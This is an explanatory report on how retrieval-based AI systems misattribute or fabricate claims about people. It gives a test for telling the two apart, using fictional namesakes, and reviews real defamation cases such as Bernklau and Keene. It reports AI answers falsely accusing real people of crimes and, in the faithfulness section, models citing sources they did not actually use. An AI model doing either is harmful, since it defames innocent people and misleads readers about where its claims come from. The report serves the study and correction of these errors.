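# Misattribution and fabrication in retrieval-based AI answers about people

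## How retrieval systems answer questions about people

A retrieval-based system is a language model that receives documents from a search and uses them to write its answer. This technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries on its results pages, and chatbots that search the web both work this way. Their answers usually include links, so readers can look up where a statement came from. In *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that retrieval reduces some kinds of hallucination (false or unsupported output) but introduces others. The new kinds arise from bad search results and from mismatches between the search and the writing.

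Two kinds of error matter most when a retrieval-based system answers a question about a person. A misattribution is a false claim made from material in the sources that the model misread or wrongly combined, most often by applying to one person what is true of another. A fabrication is a false claim containing a person, event, quotation or detail that appears in no retrieved source. Suppose someone asks about Tobias Renwick, a fictional architect who designs libraries, and the search returns one article about his libraries and another about a different Tobias Renwick, an accountant convicted of fraud in 2019. If the answer says the architect was convicted of fraud, that is a misattribution. If it says a client sued the architect over a collapsed roof, and neither article mentions a lawsuit or a roof, that is a fabrication. Some cases are harder to classify and need a more exact test.

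Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, found both failures in a system they built to resemble those used in industry. They asked it to summarize the medical history of a patient, K. Mendoza, from hospital records. It reported Parkinson's disease, which the retrieved records did not mention. They also asked what sentences two courts had given Q. Ruiz and M. Ward. The system gave Ward's four years correctly, but instead of Ruiz's five-year sentence, it gave a right to appeal within 30 days. Leung and colleagues attributed this to the model treating facts about two separate defendants as related.

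### From the question to the cited answer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the process into seven stages. The first, indexing, happens before anyone asks a question. The system cuts each page into passages, or chunks, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic's 2024 engineering article *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a passage that mentions "the company's revenue" but no longer names the company. Similarly, a passage from a court report might open with "He pleaded guilty in March". If the sentence that names the subject is in a different passage, the model may connect the text with the wrong person. Anthropic's remedy is to have a language model write a short note on what each passage is about, usually 50 to 100 tokens, and to store the note with the passage.

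Next, the system turns the question into searches. Google's (2026) guide to its AI search features, published in May, describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds becomes searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. A question about the architect Tobias Renwick might become "Tobias Renwick buildings" and "Tobias Renwick news", and the second query omits "architect", the one word that distinguished him from the accountant. A few tools guard against this. The program in *mimeo* (2026), which compiles an expert's public work into instructions for AI agents, first runs one web search and one model call to decide whether the name fits several notable people. If it does, the user has to pick one before the program continues.

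The search usually combines two methods. Keyword search looks for the words of the query. Its standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones and adjusts for the length of the passage. Search by meaning uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the query's list with each passage's list, often by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, and takes the passages with the highest totals. Search by meaning can miss exact terms. In Anthropic's example, a search for "Error code TS-999" may find pages on error codes in general but miss the exact one. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, attribute this to the loss of fine distinctions between named things when a whole passage is compressed into one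 list.

A keyword search for Renwick can return every man of that name, while a search by meaning can return some other architect. Systems therefore combine the two methods, which *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (2026) reports is consistently better than using either alone. A common way to merge the two result lists is to score each passage by adding the reciprocals of its ranks. In the simplest version, a passage that comes first in one list and fourth in the other scores 1 + 1/4 = 1.25.

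A second step narrows the results. In Anthropic's tests, the search returned 150 passages, and a reranking model scored each one against the question and kept the top 20. The most accurate rerankers process the question and passage together, which picks up relations that are lost when the two are processed separately, but they are far too slow to run over a whole index. Shah and colleagues point out that no reranker can recover a passage that the first search missed. If either step drops the architect's pages, the model that writes the answer receives only the accountant's.

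The passages that remain are the *sources*. Throughout this report, the word means only passages that the search returned and the model received. It excludes an accurate biography that the search never found and anything the model learned in training.

The system then puts the question and the sources into one long text, and the model writes its answer as a continuation. The model can draw on both the sources and its training, and an ordinary answer does not show which words came from which. At this stage, the model may link information from one source to a person in another, or add a detail that appears in none of the sources.

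The citations come last. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers and found that 62% used markers placed directly after the statement. A marker can point to a passage that does not support the statement. On its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google advises users to click the links and check important information in more than one place because the summaries "can and will make mistakes".

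### Why people are a special case

Most people share their name with someone else. Charpentier and Coulmont (2017), in *We are not alone! (at least, most of us)*, found that half of the 7.8 million registered voters in Ohio had the same first and last name as at least one other voter in the state. Extrapolating to a population of 320 million, about that of the United States, they estimated that 95.1% of people would have a namesake. Most of those namesakes will never appear on a web page that a search could return. Still, a search for a private individual is likely to have more than one possible match.

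Search systems also favour famous people. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) wrote test questions about 2,093 names that several people share. Each question contained enough information to identify the person. "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" can only refer to the trombonist, yet one search system ranked the president's page first and the musician's sixth. The best of the four systems tested put the right page first for 77.1% of questions about the most popular person with a name and 59.1% of questions about the others. The figures for a plain word-matching system were 28.2% and 7.3%. The best system got every question right for only 36.1% of the names.

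Those systems are five years old, and their scores are a poor guide to today's search engines. The underlying difficulty remains, because a method that matches words can't tell two identical names apart by the names alone. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested BM25, a keyword search method, on the titles of 144,523 scientific papers, many of which use the same short name for different inventions. BM25 ranked the right paper first for 85.1% of unique names, 59.4% of shared names, and 52.8% of names with at least 20 bearers. These results may not carry over fully to people, since a question about a person often includes a helpful detail such as a town or profession, but the drop is large enough to be a concern.

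Misattribution can happen even when names are unique, because one article often names several people in different roles. A report of a trial may name the defendant, the victim, two witnesses, the judge and the journalist who wrote it, all within a few lines of the word "fraud". If an answer calls a witness the defendant, a reader who skims the linked article will find both the name and the crime, and may accept the answer.

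A system that mixes up two people in a court report also does a different kind of harm from one that mixes up two companies' revenues. The result may be a criminal accusation against an innocent person, with a link to a genuine newspaper article as apparent proof.

### The vocabulary of checking

Schreieder and colleagues found that researchers use different terms for much the same work. The term is "citation" in 75% of the papers they reviewed, "attribution" in 62% and "quotation" in 13%, with some papers using more than one. "Attribution" can cause confusion because in this literature it usually means linking a piece of text to its source, whereas misattribution, as defined above, concerns the link between a fact and a person. A misattributed statement can therefore have a well-formed citation.

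Checking an answer starts with splitting it into *claims*, statements that a person could verify separately. "Tobias Renwick, an architect, designed two libraries and won a prize in 2016" contains three claims, about his profession, the libraries and the prize. A source *supports* a claim when a reader would accept that the source says what the claim says. An article that reads "Renwick's second library opened in May" supports the claim about the libraries if it is plainly about the architect and his own designs, but it doesn't support the claim about the prize. A supported claim can still be false, because the source may be wrong.

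A *checker* is an automatic method for judging whether a source supports a claim. One common type is the *entailment model*, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another, a task called natural language inference (NLI). Given the text "A court convicted the accountant Tobias Renwick of fraud in 2019", the model should accept "The accountant Tobias Renwick has a fraud conviction" and reject "The architect Tobias Renwick has a fraud conviction". The other common type is a general language model instructed to act as a judge. Schreieder and colleagues report that entailment models are the main way to test whether an answer can be traced to its sources.

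Two numbers describe how good a checker is. *Sensitivity* is the share of real errors of a given kind that the checker flags:

sensitivity = errors of that kind flagged ÷ all errors of that kind

Sensitivity is measured separately for each kind of error because an overall rate can obscure poor performance on one kind. For example, if a test set has 90 fabrications and 10 misattributions, a checker that flags 81 of the fabrications and 3 of the misattributions catches 84% of all errors but only 30% of misattributions. Sensitivity also has to be read alongside false alarms, because a useless checker that flags every claim would reach 100%.

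Many checkers give each claim a score instead of a yes or no, and someone then has to choose a cutoff below which a claim counts as unsupported. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on that cutoff. It is the chance that the checker gives a random supported claim a higher score than a random unsupported one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose that two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a supported and an unsupported claim, the checker ranks three correctly and one incorrectly (0.6 against 0.7), so its AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

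### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Researchers often call an answer faithful when it agrees with its sources, but others use the word to mean that the model actually used the source it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's night-life. A model may take the answer from the first document and cite it. It may also produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite the first document because it matches. The answer and citation are the same in both cases, and the source supports the claim, but the model used the source to produce the answer only in the first case. Wallat and colleagues call the second pattern post-rationalization. It can also lead a model to cite the night-life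 document, which mentions Berlin but doesn't support the claim that it is the capital.

In the rest of this report, *support* means that a source agrees with a claim, and *citation faithfulness* means only that the model used the cited source to produce the claim. Wallat and colleagues define faithfulness more narrowly, requiring support as well. The broader definition is more useful for errors about people. If a model reads about the accountant's conviction in an article and attributes it to the architect, its citation of the article is faithful, but the article does not support the claim.

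It is hard to measure how often citations are unfaithful, because the text of an answer does not show what led the model to write a given sentence. To study this, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built for retrieval, answer real users' questions, then copied a few words of its answer into another passage and asked again. When the altered passage was one that the search had returned but the model had not cited, the model now cited it in 57% of the cases in which the original statement reappeared, compared with 12% for random passages.

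Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, counted every case, and compared the results with runs in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the citation moved to the cartoon. On two sets of Wikipedia questions, 14.0% and 14.8% of citations moved, compared with 9.1% on a third set and 2.9% on a set drawn from web pages.

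The two studies used different models and different scoring, so the gap between 57% and 15% can't be attributed to either change alone. Both measured how easily a planted phrase attracts a citation, not how often citations in everyday answers are unfaithful. In practice, someone checking a statement about a person can open the link and see whether the page supports it, but can't tell which passage, if any, the model took it from.

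## Telling a misattributed statement from an invented one

Some false statements about a person are hard to classify using only the definitions of misattribution and fabrication. A more exact test is to check whether each part of the statement appears in the sources, and then whether any source connects the parts.

### A test for false claims

Suppose that a search for "Tobias Renwick" returns three passages about the fictional architect, the accountant who shares his name, and people around them:

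- Library article: "Tobias Renwick's second library opened in Leeds in May 2018. 'A library should be the warmest room in town,' said Maria Osei, the council leader, as she thanked the architect."
- Trial report: "In June 2019 a Hull jury convicted the accountant Tobias Renwick of fraud. His business partner, Helen Marsh, had reported him to the police in 2017."
- Bookkeeper article: "Police have charged Colin Dace, the bookkeeper at Renwick and Marsh's firm, with forging invoices. Dace denies the charge and will stand trial in January 2020."

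The test starts from a claim already known to be false, for example from court records. It has four steps:

1. Write the claim as a full sentence and list its parts: the person, the act, any other party, the time and the legal status. Replace "he" or a bare name with the person the answer is about, and keep whatever identifies that person, such as a profession.
2. Look for each part in all the passages the model received, including those the answer does not cite. A paraphrase counts as a match, but the same name on a different person does not.
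3. If a part appears in none of the passages, the claim is a fabrication.
4. If every part appears, look for a passage that connects them as the claim does. If there is none, the claim is a misattribution. If there is one, the source supports the claim, and the mistake is in the source.

The identifying details in step 1 are essential. If a reader splits "The architect Tobias Renwick has a fraud conviction" into "Tobias Renwick is an architect" and "Tobias Renwick has a fraud conviction", each half matches a passage and the error goes unnoticed. The exact legal status matters for a similar reason, so "charged" should be kept separate from "convicted". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, likewise recommend keeping "X is true" separate from "X is likely true" when splitting an answer into claims.

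The connection in step 4 can be implicit. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) lets annotators combine a text with common knowledge to support a claim, as long as common knowledge alone would not support it. By that standard, a report that boiling water spilled on Max's hand supports the claim that water over 80 degrees Celsius spilled on it.

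### The test applied to six answers

Suppose an AI answer includes the sentence, "The architect Tobias Renwick has a 2019 fraud conviction." The architect appears in the library article, and the 2019 fraud conviction appears in the trial report. No passage connects the architect with the crime, so this is a misattribution. This type is called *merging*, in which an answer presents facts about two or more people as facts about one.

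An AI answer reads, "The accountant Tobias Renwick reported his business partner, Helen Marsh, to the police in 2017." Every detail appears in the trial report, but Marsh reported Renwick. This is a *role swap*, in which the answer gives one person named in the source the role of another.

A quotation given to the wrong speaker is also a misattribution. An example is "'A library should be the warmest room in town,' the architect said." The words are genuine, but Osei spoke them while the architect was being thanked. If nobody in the sources had spoken them, the quotation would be a fabrication, even though the architect is real.

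The statement "A jury convicted Colin Dace of forging invoices" is also a misattribution. The bookkeeper article mentions Dace and the forgery, but the jury's conviction comes from the trial report and concerns someone else. The classification would be less clear if the search had returned only the bookkeeper article, because no passage would then mention a conviction. It still makes sense to call the error a misattribution, since the article describes a real prosecution and the answer misreports its stage. A three-year prison sentence for Dace would be a fabrication, because nothing in the sources corresponds to it. This way of drawing the line is a convention, and people who classify errors together should agree on it before they start.

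A system might write "The architect's second library opened in May 2018" and link to the trial report. The claim is true and the library article supports it, so only the citation is wrong, and the statement is neither a misattribution nor a fabrication. Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research tools, call such a statement "misgrounded". A system can also invent the link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that commercial systems may write web addresses from memory instead of copying them from pages they have visited.

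The statement "In 2021 a client sued the architect over a collapsed roof" is a fabrication if the sources mention the architect but not the client, the lawsuit or the roof.

Readers outside the company that runs the system usually see the linked pages, not the passages the model received. If part of a statement is missing from those pages, it may have come from a passage the answer doesn't link to, and even a part that appears on them may not have been in the passages the model received. Finding out which passages the model received requires the system's logs.

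Cattan and colleagues developed a similar two-step procedure. Software first breaks each sentence into small questions and answers, such as "Who died? A man" and "How did someone die? From measles". Annotators then mark whether the reference text covers each answer. If it doesn't, the question-answer pair counts as unsupported. If it does, they judge whether the text also supports the connection between the question and the answer. In one case, a model summarized a news story about a paraglider's fall and placed the fall in the valley where the rescue team had been training, 30 miles from the real site. The story mentioned both the fall and the valley, so annotators could detect the error only by checking the connection between them.

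Three annotators judged each of 3,098 such pairs. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.72 on news summaries, 0.78 on biographies and 0.67 on answers from AI search engines. These scores suggest that people can judge fairly consistently whether a text supports a pair, but they don't measure agreement on whether an error is an invention or a wrong connection. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, the text supported some of the pairs but not others, which is a good reason to check the parts of a sentence separately.

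### Hard cases

Some statements contain both kinds of error. In "The architect Tobias Renwick served three years in prison for fraud", the fraud comes from the trial report but the prison term is invented. The simplest solution is to split the statement into two claims, one misattributed and one fabricated. This doesn't work for "The architect defrauded a hospital", which is a single claim with an invented victim. Under step 3, it counts as a fabrication. A careful reviewer would still note that the fraud is attributed to the wrong man, because deleting only the hospital would leave an innocent man accused of fraud. *A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering* similarly recommends handling errors with several causes by identifying the earliest visible break and then recording what followed from it.

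Sometimes a source is wrong and the answer repeats it accurately. Suppose a newspaper mistakenly printed that the architect had the conviction, and the search returned that article. The claim would be false, but because the source supports it, the error would be neither a misattribution nor a fabrication. The newspaper would need to correct its article. If the search also returned a correction, the system had the right information but relied on the wrong article. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes this failure in research agents, which may favour early or prominent sources instead of cross-checking.

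A search can also return only the wrong namesake. Someone asks about the architect, the system finds only the trial report, and it answers that the architect has a fraud conviction. The model took the word "architect" from the question, so the question should count as a place where a part can come from, which makes the claim a misattribution. A strict reading of step 3 would make it a fabrication, because the word is in no source. The answer might also leave out the profession and say "Tobias Renwick has a fraud conviction". The trial report supports that sentence as written, but the person who asked will think it is about the architect. This is why step 1 replaces a bare name with the person the answer is about.

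Finally, a claim may come from the model's training and match a source by coincidence. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found this for 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims, depending on the model. If the claim is true, only its citation is unfaithful. If the model learned about the accountant's conviction in training and attributed it to the architect, the claim still counts as misattribution when the trial report is among the sources, because the test classifies a claim by its content, not by how the model arrived at it.

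### How earlier classifications divide the same errors

Researchers had been classifying such errors, mostly in automatic summaries, for years before AI search became common. The best-known classification divides them into *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations, and the meanings of these terms have shifted over time.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divided errors by where the material came from, a distinction close to the one between misattribution and fabrication. An intrinsic error misrepresents information in the document, and an extrinsic error adds information that is not there. One article in the study, about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, named Boris Johnson as the current mayor and Sadiq Khan as a likely rival. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", an intrinsic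 error because the office and the man were both in the article. Another system's summary referred to "Nigel Goldsmith", an extrinsic error because the article mentioned no Nigel.

Extrinsic material can be true, whereas a fabrication is false by definition. Maynez and colleagues found extrinsic material in 73.1% of the summaries written by BBC journalists, compared with 63.3% to 71.5% for the systems they tested. The journalists had added facts that the rest of the article did not contain.

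Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them by how the output relates to the source. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. The two definitions often agree. For example, given a text that listed the tennis players Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, a chatbot said it liked "Roger Nadal", which Ji and colleagues classify as intrinsic. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) instead calls an error extrinsic when the output is not grounded in the model's training data. A reader therefore has to check which definition each paper uses before comparing their figures.

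#### Why a namesake's crime counts as extrinsic

Under the definition used by Ji and colleagues, a fact about a person's namesake can get the same label as an invented claim. Suppose someone checks "Tobias Renwick has a 2019 fraud conviction" against the library article about the architect. The article neither mentions a conviction nor rules one out, so the claim is extrinsic, as is the invented lawsuit over the roof. Yet the conviction was not invented, and it appears in the trial report.

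Whether a claim is labeled supported, misattributed or invented depends on which text it is checked against. The same claim looks supported if a checker matches it to the trial report by name alone, but reading both articles and keeping the two men apart shows that it is a misattribution. Checkers mistakenly call it invented when they read only the wrongly accused man's page and assume that the claim has no source because the crime isn't mentioned there.

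Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination depends on three choices: what counts as the truth, which part of it the model has access to, and which source prevails when two conflict. They count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false under the chosen truth. If that truth is the library article alone, the conviction is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination, so a serious false accusation could be missed. If the truth is what happened in the world, the claim is false. A benchmark for statements about people should therefore specify whether its reference is one page, all the retrieved passages or the facts themselves.

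#### Other ways to sort errors

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) classifies errors by which part of the text is wrong. FRANK, its collection of 2,250 labelled summaries, has seven error types, which later benchmarks for checkers have reused. Three are especially relevant to statements about people. An *entity error* puts the wrong person or thing in a main role, which includes swapping two participants. A *coreference error* is a pronoun or similar reference that points to the wrong person or to nobody. An *out-of-article error* adds information that is not in the article.

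Merging can fall under any of these. If a single article names both Renwicks and a summary gives the architect the accountant's conviction, that is an entity error. If the summary describes the architect's library and continues "He has a fraud conviction", the mistake is a coreference error. If the article is only about the architect, the conviction is an out-of-article error, like the collapsed roof. Under FRANK, changing "charged" to "convicted" could also be either of two errors. It could be a *circumstance error*, which covers mistakes such as a wrong time, place or degree of certainty, or a *relation error*, because the verb changes.

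Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, compare each statement with one cited reference. In their framework, AttrScore, a statement is *attributable* if the reference fully supports it, *contradictory* if the reference conflicts with it, and *extrapolatory* if the reference contains too little information to decide. One of their questions is which apostle had a thorn in his side. The answer "Phillip" is contradictory if the cited page gives the answer as Paul. The correct answer, Paul, is extrapolatory if the cited page is about the letter called thorn.

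For statements about people, "extrapolatory" covers three quite different situations: an invented claim, a namesake's crime cited to the page of the person wrongly accused, and a true claim with the wrong link. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that complex cases can blur their categories but consider such cases very rare. That may be true for ordinary factual questions, but it is less likely for names that several people share.

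Leung and colleagues designed their classification for retrieval-based systems and presented it in 2026 at EACL, the European computational linguistics conference. It groups 16 error types by the stage of the process that caused them. Two closely resemble the distinction made here. "Fabricated content" is unverifiable information that is not in the retrieved passages, and "misinterpretation" is the misuse or misrepresentation of retrieved content. The confusion of the defendants Ruiz and Ward is a misinterpretation.

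Grouping errors by stage gives different results from grouping them by content. Leung and colleagues' annotators first chose the earliest stage that went wrong, then one or more error types within it. If the search returned only the accountant's trial report, they would record a retrieval error, even though the answer merges two people. If the system split an article so that "he" was separated from the name it referred to, they would record a chunking error. Misattributions can therefore appear under several headings, and the count for "misinterpretation" does not include all of them. Leung and colleagues also exclude faults in the documents themselves, so their scheme does not cover a newspaper's mistake that an answer repeats accurately.

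*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "fabricated entity", which is a person or thing that doesn't exist, from a "fictional attribution", which is an invented claim or quotation about a real one. Despite its name, a fictional attribution is a fabrication under the test above. It can be harder to notice than an invented person, because a search for the supposed speaker finds genuine pages.

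The table shows how the main schemes would label the six answers, assuming that the merged claim cites the library article, the model received all three passages, and the error arose when the model wrote the answer.

| Answer | Test | Ji's definition | FRANK type | AttrScore label | EACL 2026 type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect has the accountant's conviction | Misattribution (merging) | Extrinsic against the library article | Out-of-article against the library article; entity error against all three | Extrapolatory | Misinterpretation |
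| Renwick reported Marsh | Misattribution (role swap) | Intrinsic | Entity error | Contradictory | Misinterpretation |
| Architect spoke Osei's words | Misattribution (wrong speaker) | Intrinsic | Entity error | Contradictory | Misinterpretation |
| Jury convicted Dace | Misattribution (changed legal status) | Intrinsic | Circumstance or relation error | Contradictory | Misinterpretation |
| True library claim, wrong link | Citation error only | No error against all three | No error against all three | Extrapolatory | None |
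| Client sued over a roof | Fabrication | Extrinsic | Out-of-article error | Extrapolatory | Fabricated content |

### Whether the distinction is useful

The main argument for separating the two failures is that they tend to have different causes. Fabrications often fill a gap in the retrieved evidence. Leung and colleagues list invented details as one result of a search that misses relevant passages, and *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* describes agents that write weakly grounded text when their evidence is incomplete. Merging, by contrast, usually requires a passage about the wrong person, and a role swap can occur even when the search worked perfectly.

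The two errors need different remedies. Removing the accountant's pages before the model writes its answer would prevent the merged conviction but not the invented lawsuit. Leung and colleagues suggest filtering the passages beforehand to reduce their misuse, and checking the finished answer for fabricated content. The affected person's options also differ. A newspaper that correctly reported the accountant's trial has nothing to correct, so the architect has to complain to the company that runs the AI system.

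Leung and colleagues' repairs provide limited evidence. They changed how their system divided documents and passed more passages to the model. Total errors on one set of questions fell from 832 to 534, but misinterpretations fell only from 178 to 164, and fabrications rose from 34 to 53. These changes apparently did little to reduce either failure, but the experiment did not test a separate remedy for each. The counts are also rough, because a language model assigned the error types and matched the human labels only 40.3% of the time.

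The two failures also differ in how easily automatic methods detect them. Pagnoni and colleagues tested ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with one written by a person. ROUGE was best at detecting out-of-article errors, but for errors about who did what to whom, its scores correlated negatively with human judgements. This is unsurprising, since swapping two names leaves all the words in place. Newer methods do more than count shared words, but some still miss confused identities. Xu and colleagues' detector labelled 83% of test items correctly overall. On a category that includes confusion between individuals, events or periods, it scored only 27 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, and it often marked these errors as correct. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited background knowledge, so the result may not apply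 to a checker with access to the sources.

The strongest objection is that the distinction makes no difference to the person harmed. The architect can lose his clients over a false report of a fraud conviction, whether the system took the conviction from someone with the same name or made it up.

Classifying errors is also difficult. Pagnoni and colleagues had three people judge whether each sentence was factual, and the judges' agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance. For sentences that all three judged not factual, agreement on the type of error was only 0.39. Leung and colleagues did all their labelling themselves because it required expert knowledge of retrieval systems. Choosing between two categories should be easier than choosing among eight or sixteen, but there will still be mixed cases, such as the architect's supposed prison term.

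These objections are good reasons not to make a correction depend on the type of error. A company should remove a false accusation as soon as it knows the accusation is false. The distinction is useful afterwards, when engineers decide whether to fix how the system tells people apart or how it handles missing information.

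## Tracing false statements about real people to their sources

The test for telling misattribution from fabrication is harder to apply to public disputes, where the evidence is usually a screenshot, the pages the answer linked to, and the affected person's own account. This evidence is often enough to show whether a false statement came from a real source, but several of the classifications below are inferences, and some rely on allegations that no court has tested.

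| Case | What the record shows | What the system stated | Most likely error | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Bernklau | He reported on trials for abuse and fraud | He committed the crimes | Role swap | Criminal complaint refused; Microsoft added a fixed reply in 2024 |
| Jeffery Battle | He is an aerospace expert; Jeffrey Battle has a terrorism conviction | One man is both | Merging | Sent to arbitration in October 2024 |
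| Ashley MacIsaac | He is a musician; another man with his surname has a criminal record | The musician has the record | Merging | Suit filed in February 2026, discontinued in July 2026 |
| James Keene | He helped the FBI investigate a prisoner who has a life sentence | Keene has the life sentence | Role swap, by inference | Amended complaint filed on 14 October 2026 |
| Robby Starbuck | According to his complaint, the accusations have no basis | He committed sexual assault and other crimes | Fabrication, as alleged | Motion to dismiss denied on 24 July 2026 |
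| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | He is a father with no criminal record | He murdered two of his sons | Fabrication with real details | Complaint to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 |
| Two Munich publishers | Other firms faced accusations of running scams | The publishers run the scams | Merging | Injunction of 28 May 2026; Google said it would appeal |

Each of these cases became public because someone saw the statement, knew it was false and pursued it, so they are not a representative sample of the errors that AI systems make about people. Serious accusations are heavily over-represented, since few people would sue over a wrong birthplace. There are also very few cases. In Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a series on libel suits over AI output, the law professor Eugene Volokh counted two new suits as only the eighth and ninth in US courts. The table therefore can't show whether misattribution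 or fabrication is more common. Finding out would require audits of many ordinary answers.

### Cases of mistaken identity

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered criminal trials for years, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would use his articles. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the chatbot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that these were all defendants in cases he had covered. One answer gave his age as 54 and stated that he had confessed in court and shown remorse. Copilot also gave his full address and telephone number and, on request, a route to his home.

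The cause of the mix-up is less certain. Simon Thorne, the computing lecturer who wrote the Nieman Lab article, presumes that Bernklau's reports were in the model's training data, so that the model came to associate Bernklau's name with words about the crimes. Copilot can also search the web, and it may have retrieved the reports and misread them. German newspapers usually withhold defendants' full names, so the reporter's could have been the only full name on the page. That would make it easier to confuse him with the defendant, but nobody has shown that this happened here. If Copilot retrieved none of the reports, the test, applied strictly, would classify the accusations as fabrications, even though they obviously originated in his work.

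Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person could count as the author. After the Bavarian data protection office contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, then returned a few days later. Microsoft eventually added a fixed reply stating that Bernklau was not guilty. This protects Bernklau, but not other court reporters, lawyers or judges whose names appear beside other people's crimes.

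Microsoft's Bing combined facts about Jeffery Battle and Jeffrey Battle, two men whose first names differ only in the order of two letters. Volokh explains in Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models* that Bing described Jeffery Battle as an aerospace expert and adjunct professor. The next sentence began "Battle, however" and reported Jeffrey Battle's conviction for a terrorism offence. It left out the first name, the only part that would have revealed the difference. Volokh points out that an ordinary search might have shown separate stories about the two men, giving the user a chance to notice they were different people. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023. A federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024, so there is no public ruling on the error.

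AI answers can confuse two people who have the same surname but different first names. A Google AI Overview attributed another MacIsaac's criminal record to the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, so a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert in December 2025. He sued Google in February 2026 and discontinued the suit in July, before any court had ruled on who was responsible.

#### James Keene and the prisoner in his own story

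James Keene's case probably involves a swap of roles between two people in the same story. In the 1990s Keene received a ten-year sentence for a drug conspiracy. The FBI offered him early release if he could win the confidence of a fellow prisoner, the suspected serial killer Larry Hall. The television series *Black Bird* dramatizes what followed. *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025) summarizes Keene's claim that Google's AI Overview combined an old drug conviction with a current life sentence for several murders.

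The fullest account of Keene's amended complaint is a trade blog post, Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). It quotes a May 2025 statement that Keene was serving life without parole "according to Wikipedia". A later version added that the sentence was for murdering three women. According to the complaint, the Wikipedia article did not contain the claim. In June 2026, another Overview placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina.

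The life sentence and the prison both match Hall, who is serving life without parole and has been an inmate at Butner. A role swap is therefore the best explanation, although this is an inference from matching details and no court has made such a finding. Hall was convicted of kidnapping, not murder, so the system may also have turned a suspicion into a conviction before attributing it to the wrong man.

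A statement from September 2026 contains a subtler error, which someone checking only the length of Keene's sentence would miss. It correctly reports that he was sentenced to ten years but describes the offence as a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". According to the complaint, he never faced a weapons charge.

Keene alleges that Google apologized to him privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI platform. If so, the company has acknowledged the mistake without explaining it. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported in September that a federal court had let his claim go forward. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny published its account in October.

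### Cases described as invention

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements from its AI products. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists the statements, which include accusations of sexual assault, a conviction for violating a restraining order and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. Two mention an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not contend that the statements are true. Starbuck alleges that the systems also invented the sources they gave for them. If so, the statements would be fabrications, because there was no genuine page to misread.

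Four of the 22 statements are less clear because they place Starbuck at a real event, the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Earlier in 2025 he had sued Meta because its chatbot had made the same false claim, so by August real news articles mentioned both him and the riot. If a system retrieved one of these articles and presented the disputed claim as fact, that would be a misattribution. There is no evidence that this happened. Adams refers to all the products as "Google AI", and the opinion does not establish which statements, if any, followed a web search.

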